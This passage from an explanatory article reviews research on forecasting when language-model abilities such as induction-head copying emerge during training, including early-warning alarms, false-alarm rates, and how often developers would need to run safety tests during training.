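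Random timing is therefore compatible with the theory, but this doesn't show that the initial weights cause it in language models, because a new seed in the Pythia suite also changes the training batches. One could separate the two effects by training several models from the same initial weights on differently ordered data, and several from different weights on the same data in the same order. Components of clearly different strength appearing in a random order would count against the theory.

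### Forecasting a single run

If part of a mechanism forms before the ability that depends on it, researchers may be able to use that part as an early sign of the ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested this for induction heads. It used the previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit, to forecast when a model would begin to copy repeated strings.

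In the Pythia models, Howe measured how strongly the best early head attends to the previous token and how strongly the best head attends like an induction head. After 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was already 0.37, about ten times its baseline, while the induction score was 0.019. At the next stage Howe tested, the induction score was 0.93 and the models were much better at copying. Two predictions that Howe had registered beforehand failed. The previous-token score rose earlier than predicted, and the training loss was a more useful warning than predicted. Howe later predicted correctly that the previous-token head would also come first in two generations of OLMo models.

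The Pythia result establishes the order of the two stages but can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs, because the stages correspond to steps 512 and 1,000, with no checkpoint between them. Howe also says that public suites have only one run per configuration, but van der Wal and colleagues released ten seeds per size. Those runs have the same gap between checkpoints, though.

Howe trained small two-layer transformers on artificial languages and measured them often. In 30 runs that differed only in random seed, copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe set an alarm to go off when the previous-token score reached 0.10, which typically happened 975 steps before copying appeared. The alarms went off in almost the same order as the runs learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A threshold on the training loss, chosen in hindsight, gave the same correlation but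 only 50 steps of warning.

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn to copy, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The main tests were:

| Test | Forecast of when copying appears | Correct forecasts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same setup, seeds not used for calibration | 300-step range after the alarm | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
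| Wider model, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New language of the same kind | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time | 5 of 5 | 0 |

Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself. As Howe had predicted, the previous-token score now raised a false alarm in all ten models that could not learn to copy. A combined rule, which also required early signs of copying, raised no false alarms and gave 1,900 steps of warning in the runs where the model learned to copy.

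The forecast in steps also failed when Howe changed the learning rate or batch size. Halving either one more than doubled the gap between the alarm and copying. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant point, 84% of the way to the appearance of copying, so the last test in the table uses a ratio.

### How strong is the evidence for forecasting?

Howe fixed the rules before the new runs existed and reports the failures, which makes this better evidence than a warning sign found afterwards. But the registration is in Howe's own public code repository rather than with an outside body, and the evidence for the final rule comes from only five new runs. The rule also gives a wide range. For an alarm at step 5,500, the range is about step 6,100 to step 7,500, which covers most of the spread in the original 30 runs. The forecasts in steps were much more precise but held only while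 the pace of training stayed the same.

There were no false alarms in 33 blocked models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, at the 95% confidence level. Most of these models were also easy cases, because the previous-token head never formed without repetition in the data. The combined rule partly measures the ability it is supposed to forecast, so it may be closer to sensitive early detection than to forecasting.

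The biggest limitation is that researchers already knew the induction circuit in detail, whereas for most other abilities nobody knows which internal structure to watch. Warning systems can also fail. In Howe's experiments on grokking, a forecaster tuned to avoid false alarms in ordinary runs gave no useful warning when interventions changed how training proceeded.

Barez and colleagues describe another approach, by Snell and colleagues (2024), which doesn't require a known mechanism. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. Snell and colleagues measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data in small models, and used the results to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. This approach applies across models, so it doesn't give the training step at which a particular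 run will change.

According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all evidence for early warnings is retrospective, including that for the local learning coefficient. Researchers usually choose a measure that tracks a finished mechanism and then apply it to old checkpoints, as they did with grammatical attention in BERT. This lets them look for a signal that came before a known change without counting how often the same signal appears and no change follows.

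### What this means for safety tests during training

Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities during training, but if abilities can appear suddenly, a negative result at one checkpoint is weak evidence about the next. How often developers need to test depends on how much warning they get. If Howe's ratio held for a dangerous ability, the ability would appear once the model had trained 1.19 times as long as it had at the alarm. To guarantee a test between the alarm and the ability's appearance, developers would need to test each time the length of training had grown by 19%, or about 27 times between 1% of the run and the end. Testing only at every doubling could miss the warning.

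Changing the training recipe can make earlier results a poor guide. In the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, more repetition brought the transition forward, and in Howe's, the learning rate and batch size changed the amount of warning. It would therefore make sense to test again soon after changing the data, context length or optimiser settings. Small trial runs can help calibrate a warning, but a developer who can afford only one full-sized run can't measure how much the timing depends on chance.

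Another check, based on the approach of Snell and colleagues, is to fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint briefly on the ability. If the copy learns it from very little data, the original may be close to acquiring it, though nobody has shown that this predicts when the ability will appear within a run. Tests with few questions can also miss behaviour that a model shows only rarely. Barez and colleagues cite work by Jones and colleagues (2025) that extrapolates the risk of such behaviour from a small sample to up to a thousand times as many queries.

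A model can lose an ability after passing a test for it. Howe found that the induction score of the Pythia model with 70 million weights fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by the time the model had trained on 67 billion tokens. If a safeguard depends on an ability, developers need to keep testing for that ability until training ends.

Barez and colleagues propose a procedure for acting on such measurements. Developers would set an acceptable range in advance, monitor the model at checkpoints, and change the data or return to an earlier checkpoint if a measurement left that range. They would then test again as training continued. Researchers have tried parts of this procedure, but no published system carries out all of it at scale.
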